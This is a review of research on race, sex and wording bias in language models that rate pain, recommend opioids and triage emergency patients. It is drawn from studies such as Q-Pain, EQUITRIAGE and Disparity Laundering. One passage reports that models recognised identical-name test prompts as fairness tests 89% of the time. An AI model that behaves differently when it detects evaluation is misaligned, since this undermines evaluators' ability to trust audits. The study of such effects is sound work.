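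Answers differed far more between models than between patients. With explicit labels on the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 gave the White man the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, while Llama 3.2 gave it in 93%. In one case, the two doses are 0.5 and 1 milligram of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The clinical expert who wrote the cases considered both doses acceptable but chose the lower one as the reference answer for all 50 cases. The high dose is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a model that almost always chooses it probably makes little use of the details of the case.

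The same model can also give different answers depending on how it is run. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on their own computer and a more precise copy through an online provider. The two copies gave almost the same pain ratings, but the online copy chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause.

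When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote out its reasoning before answering, its pain ratings rose by 0.35 to 0.38 points, but it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often.

These differences affect every patient who uses a given system, so they are not racial or sex bias in the usual sense. They could still create a gap between groups if hospitals that serve different populations choose different models. A hospital should test the version it plans to use, because it would learn little from a published test of the same model under other settings.

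### Short answers and newer models

Young and Matthews asked for a number, a choice of treatment and a one-sentence reason. They used one wording of the instructions for each set of cases and put everything in a single message. A doctor might paste in several pages of notes and ask for a full treatment plan, which would give a model more chances to express doubt about a patient or dwell on the risk of addiction. All 50 Q-Pain cases call for an opioid, so they can't show whether models give unnecessary opioids more often to some patients than to others. The patient's age in each case also stayed the same, so the study couldn't measure bias against old people or children.

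The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, and they finalized them after seeing results from the first four models. This would matter more if they were reporting a surprising bias, but their main finding is that the predicted bias did not appear. However, they also removed the patients' scores after the pilot and added the equivalence tests after reviewing a first draft. An independent team should repeat the work with a plan fixed in advance.

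The commercial models in the study were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small or old by late 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer and larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave five models job applications, loan applications and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name, but did not ask about pain. They chose their main test in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White people and other groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

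To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers altered some of the triage rankings to create a gap of known size. When they added a gap of half a position in a ranking of four patients, the analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they added a tenth of a position, the estimate was 0.08, but its margin of error included zero, so the experiment could have missed a small bias in how the models ranked emergency patients. The results were more precise when the models scored one case at a time, and ruled out an average gap between Black and White people of more than 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

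The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved a person's rank by an average of 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race, although the data can't establish that order mattered more than race. A researcher who always listed the White patient first could easily mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

The models also seemed to detect when they were being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications with different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the four people equally every time, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. When the applications also differed in quality, the models identified it as a fairness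 test on their own only 2% of the time.

Young and Matthews showed their models one patient at a time, so the models could not compare identical cases. But a case that begins "a 38-year-old Black woman" may still resemble a test, and Young and Matthews did not measure whether the models recognised it as one.

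## Triage and medical advice for the same symptoms

When two patients differ only in race or sex, most models in these experiments rate their pain almost equally but may still give them very different advice about how urgently to seek care.

### A headache at 25, 38 and 65

In Wong's headache experiment, the patient describes two weeks of constant headache that painkillers do not relieve, with blurred vision, spots before the eyes and nausea on most mornings. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. The cause could be a tumour, a clot in the brain's veins or idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises for no known reason.

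Wong gave three models this account in seven versions. Six came from a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, and the seventh came from a 38-year-old who did not mention their sex. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. Each answer had to include a diagnosis, a severity score from 1 to 10, and a choice between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

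| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The other two models' average severity scores were as steady as Claude's, varying by less than one point across the seven versions.

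The gaps at 25 are unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence is weakest of the three for Gemini, which referred seven men and no women (p = 0.011). The three answer options measured urgency only crudely. Many answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for a woman called for urgent or prompt evaluation, so the real difference in how soon men and women would see a doctor may be smaller than the table suggests.

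Wong attributes the gap to "diagnostic substitution". IIH is five to nine times more common in women than in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. On this account, a model given "25-year-old woman" attributes the symptoms to IIH and recommends an appointment, because doctors usually manage IIH outside the emergency room. When the patient is a man, the model gives more weight to a tumour and treats the case as an emergency. IIH is much rarer after menopause, which would explain why the gap disappears at 65.

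Gemini's diagnoses fit this account fairly well. It named IIH in all 60 answers about women of 25 and 38, in 23 of 30 answers about men of 25, in eight of 30 about men of 38, and never at 65. The other two models' diagnoses fit less well. Claude named IIH in every answer about a 25-year-old of either sex, but for 96.7% of the men it also listed a possible tumour or other mass. GPT named IIH for 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a far smaller gap than the 60 points in its referrals.

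Gemini mentioned a tumour in 26 of its 30 answers about 25-year-old women but sent none of them to the emergency room, so mentioning a tumour was not enough to change the advice either. The advice probably depends on how much weight the model gives each possible diagnosis, which a count of diagnoses does not measure. A follow-up experiment could test Wong's explanation directly by stating the diagnosis in the prompt and varying only the patient's sex.

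### Is it bias to use a base rate?

A doctor who ignored that IIH is more common in women would diagnose less accurately. Suppose that in one region in one year, a tumour causes this headache in 10 young men and 10 young women, while IIH causes it in 10 young men and 80 young women. These numbers are invented, but the eight-to-one ratio of women to men with IIH is within the range Wong cites. A tumour is then the cause for half of the men but only one in nine of the women, so a model is right to list IIH first for a young woman.

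The higher likelihood of IIH is not a reason to make her wait. In this example, equal numbers of women and men have tumours, so sending only the men to the emergency room would delay care for half of the patients with tumours. IIH also needs prompt treatment, because it can permanently damage the optic nerve and threaten the patient's sight. Triage depends on how much harm a delay could do under each possible cause. Wong therefore argues that a model should judge urgency from the symptoms, separately from its guess at the diagnosis.

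Emergency departments have limited capacity, so an urgent appointment might be good advice if a clinic can see a patient with probable IIH within a day or two. In that case, the models may have sent too many men to the emergency room rather than too few women. Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the case and accepts that the experiment cannot show which referral rate was closer to correct.

Claude's answers weaken this defence, though. It diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 answers about 38-year-old women and sent all of these women to the emergency room. Women of 25 and 38 are both of childbearing age, so the base rate for IIH can't justify referring 7% of the 25-year-olds and 100% of the 38-year-olds. In Claude, at least, a fact about who gets IIH seems to have led to advice that the fact doesn't support.

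All 630 answers concern a single set of symptoms, and they can't show how often models make this kind of mistake with other complaints.

### Swapping the sex of thousands of emergency patients

In May 2026, six months before their pain study, Young and Matthews published a broader test, *EQUITRIAGE*. They wrote 9,346 pairs of vignettes from the records of adults who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The vignettes in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five models assigned each patient one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index.

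The flip rate ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The table also shows the ratio of flips that made the woman's case less urgent to flips that made the man's less urgent. The last column gives the flip rate after the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against the woman per flip against the man | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
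| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

The flips in the last column are probably random, because the two vignettes in a pair should be identical once the name, age and sex are removed. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, these flips are about as common as those between a man and a woman, or more common. The comparison is rough, because a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age. Still, Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate looks much more like inconsistency than sex bias.

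The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 4%. For Gemini, the figures were 6.7% and 5.0%. Both gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance in which patients the researchers sampled. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral had no clear lean, and Nemotron leaned slightly against men. So two of the five models tended to undertriage women, or rate them as less urgent than otherwise identical men.

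Young and Matthews also replaced some patients' names with others typical of the same sex and race. This changed DeepSeek's answer in 9.9% of pairs, with no tendency in either direction, which again suggests that many of its flips have nothing to do with sex. The same change flipped 18.5% of Gemini's answers, more than changing the name and sex together. But the researchers compared answers from this test, which they ran through a different online provider, with answers from the first provider. Repeating identical prompts with the new provider changed only 0.4% of answers, so many of the flips may come from switching providers rather than names.

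The tendency to rate women as less urgent was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Base rates could again be part of the reason, since heart attacks are more common in men, particularly before old age. But heart attacks can be deadlier in women even where they are rarer. Young and Matthews cite Vaccarino and colleagues, who found that women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age.

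Gemini's answers also do not follow the base rates by age. Across all complaints, it slightly favoured women among patients aged 18 to 44, but favoured men among older patients, with a ratio of 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those over 65. A model tracking only heart attack risk should disadvantage younger women most, because their risk is furthest below men's. In Wong's experiment, by contrast, a newer Gemini model disadvantaged only the younger women, so the pattern across these models is more complicated than a general rule that women's symptoms are less urgent.

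Checking a model against patients' outcomes would probably miss a bias of this size. Among patients DeepSeek placed at the same level, the shares of men and women the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. After flips in opposite directions cancel out, DeepSeek's bias affects about four pairs in a hundred, too few to change those admission rates much.

All five models also made errors that affected all patient groups. They chose the same urgency level as the hospital's staff in only 35% to 44% of cases. Gemini gave the most urgent level to 1.6% of patients, while staff gave it to 16.8%.

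Models can also learn a sex difference directly from human triage. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to reproduce the decisions in French triage records, then swapped the patients' sex. The model treated men and women differently in a consistent way, as did another tested on the Boston records. Young and Matthews describe related work by Guerra-Adames and colleagues on more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which patients received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when presented as female. The 2025 paper cautions that its audit shows patterns in documents, and that conclusions about bedside care would need clinicians to re-triage patients without knowing their sex.

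### Race: more urgency for Black patients

Human triage has tended to disadvantage Black patients. Young and Matthews cite Schrader and Lewis, who found that African American patients received less urgent triage levels and waited longer than White patients with matching cases. Language models now often favor Black patients instead.

The largest experiment is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, some of whom later studied opioid recommendations. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Nine models gave 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, each with up to 32 descriptions of the patient. The models tended to recommend more urgent or more invasive care for patients from marginalised groups, which resembles the group's later finding about opioids for homeless patients.

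Hospitals may eventually use several models together so that they can correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such teams also correct bias. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first judged a patient separately, then read some or all of the others' answers and revised their own over two rounds. Finally, the model was asked to combine the five answers into one decision. The study tested five models with four arrangements of which copies could read which answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times on 120 cases from the Boston records.

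In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams on average rated the Black version of the patients as more urgent than the White version. In the other three runs, the averages were equal. The gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. Across roughly 7,200 pairs of final decisions, the teams gave both versions the same level in 92% of pairs, rated the Black version as more urgent in 438, and the White version in 121. Teams of Llama models accounted for 70 of the 438 and none of the 121.

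All 60 runs use the same 120 patients, so they are not independent confirmations of the result. A few of those cases could produce the difference in every run, and Wang and colleagues do not estimate how much the result would vary with other patients. But the five models come from different developers, and it would be surprising if they all differed in the same direction by chance.

Like Black patients, Hispanic and Asian patients were usually rated more urgent than White patients, Hispanic patients in 19 of the 20 combinations and Asian patients in 18. Because every comparison uses the White version as the baseline, these gaps don't show whether the other labels raise a patient's rated urgency or the word "White" lowers it.

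One case shows why discussion did not help. A 47-year-old man who previously survived a cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as White, all five copies of the model Qwen3 chose level 3. When he was described as Black, three copies chose the more urgent level 2 and two chose level 3. Those two switched after reading the others' answers, so the team's final choice was unanimously level 2. A team can average out random errors, but when its members share a tendency, discussion may eliminate the minority answers. The gap was larger after discussion than in the copies' first answers in 12 of the 20 combinations and smaller in seven.

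A doctor who reviewed either version of this case would see a reasonable decision with full agreement, and the models' explanations would not have helped the doctor notice the difference between versions. When Wang and colleagues reran part of the experiment with two models that had to give reasons, the two versions received different final levels in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 reasons behind those decisions mentioned race.

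Extra urgency for Black patients can do harm, even if it seems to correct human bias. Wang and colleagues argue that emergency departments have limited resources, and that unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. Moving one patient forward in a queue also moves another back, and if the two differ only in a label, the one who waits longer has a fair complaint, whatever their race. A push towards urgency would still sometimes bring a model's answer closer to the staff's, because all five models placed patients at a less urgent level than the hospital had recorded more often than at a more urgent one.

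The effect of a label may also depend on the rest of the case. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of race and sex. According to Young and Matthews, the study found that language models were more robust than older machine-learning methods but showed preferences for some groups in particular clinical situations.

### Patients who later got worse

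Most of these experiments have no known right answer. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Jarrett and colleagues that checked models' choices against what later happened to real patients. Using emergency department records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, the researchers paired patients who had looked about equally sick on arrival, one of whom later deteriorated while the other did not. Three open models had to choose which patient should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who deteriorated well over half the time.

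The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. They tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Loaded wording did more harm than neutral wording. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

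This evidence is valuable because every harmful switch involves a patient who did get worse, but it does not show that the models' associations are false. Frequent visitors may be less likely, on average, to deteriorate on any one visit. A model that had correctly learned this would still make harmful switches here, because the researchers attached the label to patients they knew had deteriorated. As with IIH, an association that is true of a group can still lead a model to neglect a member who is in danger.

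The result for race is also compatible with *Disparity Laundering*. If a model treats Black patients as slightly more urgent, adding "Black" to the summary of the patient who will deteriorate makes the right choice more likely, and a count of harmful switches would not include that effect.

Beth Israel Deaconess supplied records for Jarrett's study, *EQUITRIAGE* and *Disparity Laundering*. Peculiarities of one hospital's patients or record-keeping could therefore affect all three.

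*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect cues about patients, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and found that models discriminated based on such cues in emergency triage. An audit that changes only race and sex could miss this bias.

### How much of this is about pain

Most of these studies measure how urgent a model considers a case and don't have it rate the patient's pain. Under the American triage rules, severe pain doesn't always make a patient urgent, so a bias in urgency may not be a bias in judging pain.

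Wong's severity scores cover more than pain, and the models could have treated the young man and the young woman as being in equal pain, with only the cause differing. Jarrett's standard was deterioration, and a patient can be in agony without deteriorating. The study may still matter for people with painful long-term conditions such as sickle cell disease, who often need repeated emergency treatment and could easily be labeled frequent visitors.

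*EQUITRIAGE* comes somewhat closer to testing judgments of pain, because many of its patients came to hospital with pain. DeepSeek's flips went against women by 2.4 to one for abdominal pain and by 2.3 to one in a category for other kinds of pain, close to its ratio for all complaints. The vignettes did not include the patient's own pain score, so the models had to rely on the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. Flips against women might reflect an estimate that the woman was in less pain, or that her pain had a less dangerous cause.

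Only *Disparity Laundering* also asked for a decision about pain treatment. The teams chose a painkiller level from 0 (none) to 3 (a strong opioid). All five models gave the Black version slightly stronger painkillers on average, but the largest gap was 0.017 points, equivalent to moving the Black patient up one step in about one case in 60. Many of the cases, like the man with the fever, did not involve pain, so the gap might be larger among patients who needed a painkiller. The gap is again in the opposite direction from the one in most American hospital records.

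Children are missing from much of this evidence. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded patients under 18, and Wong's youngest patient was 25. The question matters for children too. Young and Matthews cite a study of 339,400 visits to children's emergency departments in which demographic factors influenced the treatment staff gave.

### Advice to the public and systems in use

Many people consult software before they see a doctor or nurse, when no professional is there to overrule bad advice. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit of three consumer products, Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI. Researchers entered identical symptoms for men and women, including symptoms of acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart suddenly receives too little blood. The products gave men and women different advice about how urgently to seek care, and ranked their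 possible diagnoses differently. The audit was small and exploratory, its patients were invented, and not all symptom checkers rely on language models. The audit is further evidence that chest pain deserves particular attention, but it can't show how often women receive worse advice.

Some consumer tools are unsafe for patients of any group. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, republished in summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that the product's advice was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies.

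None of the language model experiments in this section observed a system helping to decide real patients' care. There is little evidence from systems in actual use, and it mostly concerns other kinds of software. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advised triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. An average improvement like this could coexist with a gap between groups of patients.

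Young and Matthews describe work by Obermeyer and colleagues on a widely used American algorithm that affected millions of people. The algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their healthcare as a measure of their need. It was not a language model and did not assess pain, but it shows that a biased system can reach patients on a large scale. Testing it with invented patients might never have revealed the problem, which came from how much care real people had been able to get.

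The review *AI Triage in Primary Care* says that evaluations of telephone and digital triage suggest worse outcomes for ethnic minorities, displaced people and people with low incomes, but that figures "remain sparse". Omar's team announced plans in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* to try models in hospitals and measure their effects. Unlike written cases, such trials could show whether nurses notice and correct a model's small biases or adopt them.

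## Patients' own accounts and the wording of their records

In most of these experiments, models judged short, tidy cases that researchers had written or edited. In ordinary use, a model might instead receive a patient's long account of years of pain, or notes by a doctor who doubted the patient. The wording of such texts can change a model's answer even when the patient's race and sex stay the same.

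### Scoring a patient's story

Some pain specialists ask patients to write about their pain in their own words, but reading these accounts takes time. *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience* (Amidei, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could assess them. The study used accounts in Spanish by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain and that no scan or blood test can confirm. The patients described how their pain began, how it affected their work and family, and which treatments they had tried. GPT-4 scored each account from 0 to 10 for disability and for severity, which covered both pain and overall suffering. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had scored the same accounts for an earlier study.

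The table shows the typical gap between scores. It is a root-mean-square figure, which gives large disagreements extra weight.

| Scores compared | Severity | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 and the experts' average | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| The same score for every patient and the experts' average | 1.45 | 1.98 |

GPT-4's scores were about as close to the experts' average as the experts' scores were to each other, although an average is easier to match than one person's score. The last row shows the error from giving every patient the experts' overall average without reading any of the stories. On severity, GPT-4's error was only about a sixth lower than that.

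Much of GPT-4's remaining error on severity came from scoring higher than the experts, averaging 8.1 to their 7.4. Without that constant difference, the error would have been about 0.9. Amidei and colleagues call this a slight overestimate, but GPT-4 may have been closer to what the patients felt, because the experts were also observers, and observers usually rate pain lower than patients do. GPT-4 scored higher even though its prompt included instructions not to inflate scores and to consider whether coping strategies made the pain less severe.

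Agreement with experts matters less than agreement with patients, because a model could match the experts by repeating their mistakes. The patients had also completed the Revised Fibromyalgia Impact Questionnaire, which asks about symptoms and limitations over the past week. GPT-4's severity scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.36 or 0.43, depending on the temperature setting, and the experts' scores at 0.41. These differences mean little, because with only 43 patients the margin of error on the 0.43 is roughly 0.15 to 0.65. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the patients' answers, surely in part because their stories covered years rather than a week.

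A correlation also can't detect underestimation, because it would have been the same if GPT-4 had scored every patient three points lower. Testing for underestimation would require the patients' own ratings on the same scale. Some accounts did contain such ratings, but GPT-4 could have copied them, as models did in the pilot by Young and Matthews. GPT-4's explanation for one score of 4 includes the fact that the patient's pain had fallen from 8 or 9 to 3 or 4.

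Amidei and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, so their study does not test for bias. The team is now recruiting adults with chronic pain to write accounts and answer a survey, according to *AI can help us understand chronic pain better*, a statement from UOC, the Spanish university that led the work. The team will use the material to train a new tool called AINarratives.

Patients' words seem to contain information about how much pain they are in. Norel, Gewandter and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Patients' Open-Ended Narratives of Chronic Pain Into Quantitative Measures*, analysed interviews with people who had chronic back pain. A program measured how close the patients' sentences were in meaning to statements such as "I am satisfied with my capacity for work". The results differed between people with low and high pain.

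A larger project will use patients' own scores as the standard. In *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to train a language model on the medical notes of American veterans with chronic pain. The model will classify pain as severe (7 or more out of 10) or not, and the team will compare its classifications with surveys that 3,725 veterans completed. They expect results in the first half of 2027. If the model underestimates the veterans' pain, the error could come from the model or from the notes, which contain only what a clinician chose to write down.

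### Whom clinicians doubt in writing

A doctor who writes that a patient "claims to have taken her insulin", rather than "took her insulin", implies doubt. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from one American health system for wording that undermines a patient's credibility. Some of this wording, such as "claims", "insists" or "drug-seeking", casts doubt on the patient's honesty. Other terms, such as "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness), cast doubt on the patient's competence. The researchers' program considered context, so it counted "insists he has stopped drinking" but not insisting on seeing a cardiologist.

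Only 0.8% of notes contained such wording. Compared with White patients, the odds were 29% higher for Black patients, 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients, after adjustment for insurance, addiction, mental illness, hospital department and other details. Contrary to a common stereotype, clinicians used terms for drug-seeking less often about Black patients than about others.

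Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a much broader definition of doubt and found it in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes. Their list of terms includes "reports", "states" and "denies", which clinicians routinely use for anything they have not seen themselves. "Claims" appeared in only 0.3% of notes. The odds that a note contained at least one listed term were 21% higher for Black patients than for White patients.

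Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, looked for stigmatising wording about diabetes, drug use or chronic pain. They found it in one in 40 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients. More experienced physicians used it less.

The evidence is weaker for women. *Testimonial Injustice*, a 2021 study of clinic notes, found that doctors were more likely to put women's words in quotation marks than men's (odds ratio 1.22). Quotation marks can imply disbelief, as when a doctor writes that a patient had a "reaction" to a drug. But the doctors were no more likely to use judgemental words about women than about men, or to report what women told them as hearsay.

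These differences could create a racial gap that a counterfactual test would miss. A model that reacts to the word "claims" the same way for everyone would pass the test, but it could still recommend less treatment for Black patients overall because their notes contain more such words.

The most explicit words are too rare to produce a large gap by themselves. In the data from Beach and colleagues, wording that cast doubt on the patient's honesty appeared in 0.65% of notes about Black patients and 0.42% of notes about White patients. Even if each of those notes cut the chance of strong pain relief by 20 percentage points, the gap between the groups would be only about 0.05 percentage points. But patients had eight or nine notes each on average, so a model that reads a whole record is more likely to encounter such wording than one that reads a single note. Beach and colleagues also regard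 the explicit words as a small part of the doubt in these records, since doctors convey it in subtler ways too.

### One loaded sentence

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how such wording affects nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral notes about four patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with knee pain and obesity, one with cirrhosis, and one with widespread pain that might be fibromyalgia. They then reworded up to 21 phrases in each note to cast doubt on the patient, blame them or demean them. "Still has 10/10 pain", for example, became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". They left vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. The models chose from four treatment options, which for sickle cell disease were painkillers of increasing strength.

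Every model tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained loaded phrases. A single loaded sentence caused a significant shift, and adding more increased it. Phrases that expressed doubt affected treatment the most. Each note also came in 128 versions with different names, ages and other personal details, but these affected treatment far less than the wording did. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which physicians who read stigmatising notes also treated patients less aggressively.

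Loaded wording affected treatment most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that when no test can confirm an illness, a model has less evidence to weigh against an expression of doubt.

The models also rated their attitude to each patient on a scale designed for clinicians, which covers how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort. Loaded wording worsened these ratings for every model and condition, most of all for sickle cell disease. A model's treatment choice can therefore stay fairly stable while its other judgements about the patient change. Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied patients' income and housing.

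Some of the loaded phrases change the information in the note as well as its tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient sometimes needs more oxycodone, an opioid, than his prescription allows. In the loaded note, he "frequently overuses" it, and he has also been swearing at a nurse. A doctor could reasonably treat frequent overuse as new information. This problem is smaller for most of the phrases that express doubt, because they don't change the medical facts.

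A model that recommends weaker treatment because of the word "claims" is relying on a judgement whose grounds it cannot check. The clinician who wrote the note has met the patient and may have noticed something that justifies doubt, but the note should then record what it was.

The most intensive option for the sickle cell patient, 4 milligrams of hydromorphone, was also not clearly the best. That is four times the high dose in the Q-Pain example. He takes large doses of opioids at home and might need that much, but he is also sleepy and not tolerating his oxygen mask, so a careful doctor might start lower.

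The experiment used only one basic note per condition, so it can't show how large the effect would be across real records. Jarrett's triage study gives some support from real cases, since loaded wording did more harm there too.

### When software drafts the note

Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that use language models to listen to a consultation and draft a note for the doctor to edit. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions from clinics at the University of California, Irvine. At least one of 251 stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones, so clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them.

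The percentages probably overstate the problem. "Control" makes up about a third of the flagged terms in the drafts, and it must often refer to controlling blood pressure or diabetes. "Failure" will often mean heart failure.

When clinicians edited the scribes' drafts, they added "states" in 1,176 places and "apparently" in 853. Both words can imply doubt. "Apparently" was the seventh most common flagged term in the final notes but was not in the top 30 in the drafts. The scribes therefore seem to hedge patients' statements less than doctors do, but any model that later reads the record will read the doctors' version. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the notes by patients' race or sex, so it is unclear whether scribes would narrow the gaps that Beach and colleagues found.

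### Emotional patients and hesitant ones

Patients also differ in how they describe their symptoms. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes models' advice. They used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' descriptions in a more emotional, colloquial tone or a more hesitant, anxious one. In other versions, they swapped or removed the patient's gender. Ten physicians and five models judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of three physicians who had read the original description.

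On the original cases, GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The emotional tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, never lost more than four points but was the least accurate on the original cases. Random variation alone is unlikely to have caused the larger drops, because it should lower accuracy on the original cases just as much.

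A rewrite may accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, and Qwen2.5's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, partly because the researchers had selected the cases for the physicians' consistency. *The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier comparison from 2025, also found that changes in gender and style altered models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

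The models generally recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and they often did so even more when the descriptions were rewritten. A patient who describes symptoms emotionally may therefore get more care from a model than a calm patient with the same symptoms. A sceptical doctor's wording had the opposite effect in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, and those in *Sense and Sensitivity* were old when the paper appeared in September 2026. The models were not asked to rate pain in either experiment.

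Dialect is another difference in style that often varies with race. Young and Matthews cite evidence that models discriminate by race based on dialect alone. Dialect also changed models' advice in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. None of the pain experiments described so far varied dialect, so its effect on pain ratings is unknown. A researcher could give a model the same patient's story in standard English and in African American English, then compare the ratings.

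### Pain records in four languages

Such tests on real notes require a large collection with reliable labels, and most existing collections are in a single language. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) released *PAINT*, which covers English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. It combines 2,963 questions from medical licensing exams with 17,795 clinical texts, such as discharge summaries and cancer reports. The labels distinguish texts that only mention pain, such as "She has no pain", from texts in which the patient has it.

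Three language models labelled each text, and a pain label counted only if all three agreed. Ten clinicians checked samples of the results. For the clinical texts, the pain labels scored between 0.91 and 1.00 against the clinicians' judgements, where 1 is perfect.

A researcher could use *PAINT* to check whether a model recognises pain as reliably in women's notes as in men's, or in Japanese as in English. Comparisons by race would be harder because almost none of the Spanish or Japanese texts state the patient's ethnicity. Most of the American discharge summaries and Brazilian hospital records do, but the clinicians did not check the ethnicity labels.

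Requiring three models to agree also removes difficult cases. It excludes 7% to 11% of the exam questions in each language and up to 32% of the clinical texts in one collection. On the excluded exam questions, even GPT-5 often failed to tell whether the patient was in pain. Bias may be most likely to affect a model's answers on ambiguous texts like these, so a test that leaves them out could make the model look fairer than it is.

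*PAINT* contains no pain scores from patients, only what clinicians and exam writers wrote. A model could match *PAINT*'s labels perfectly and still miss any pain that a clinician had disbelieved, overlooked or left out of the notes.

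## Attempts to reduce the bias

A remedy can close the gap between two groups by making results better for one or worse for the other, so a good test has to report the results for each group as well as the gap. Researchers first tried to reduce the bias in clinicians and have more recently tried to reduce it in models, where one correction can affect every patient whose case the model judges.

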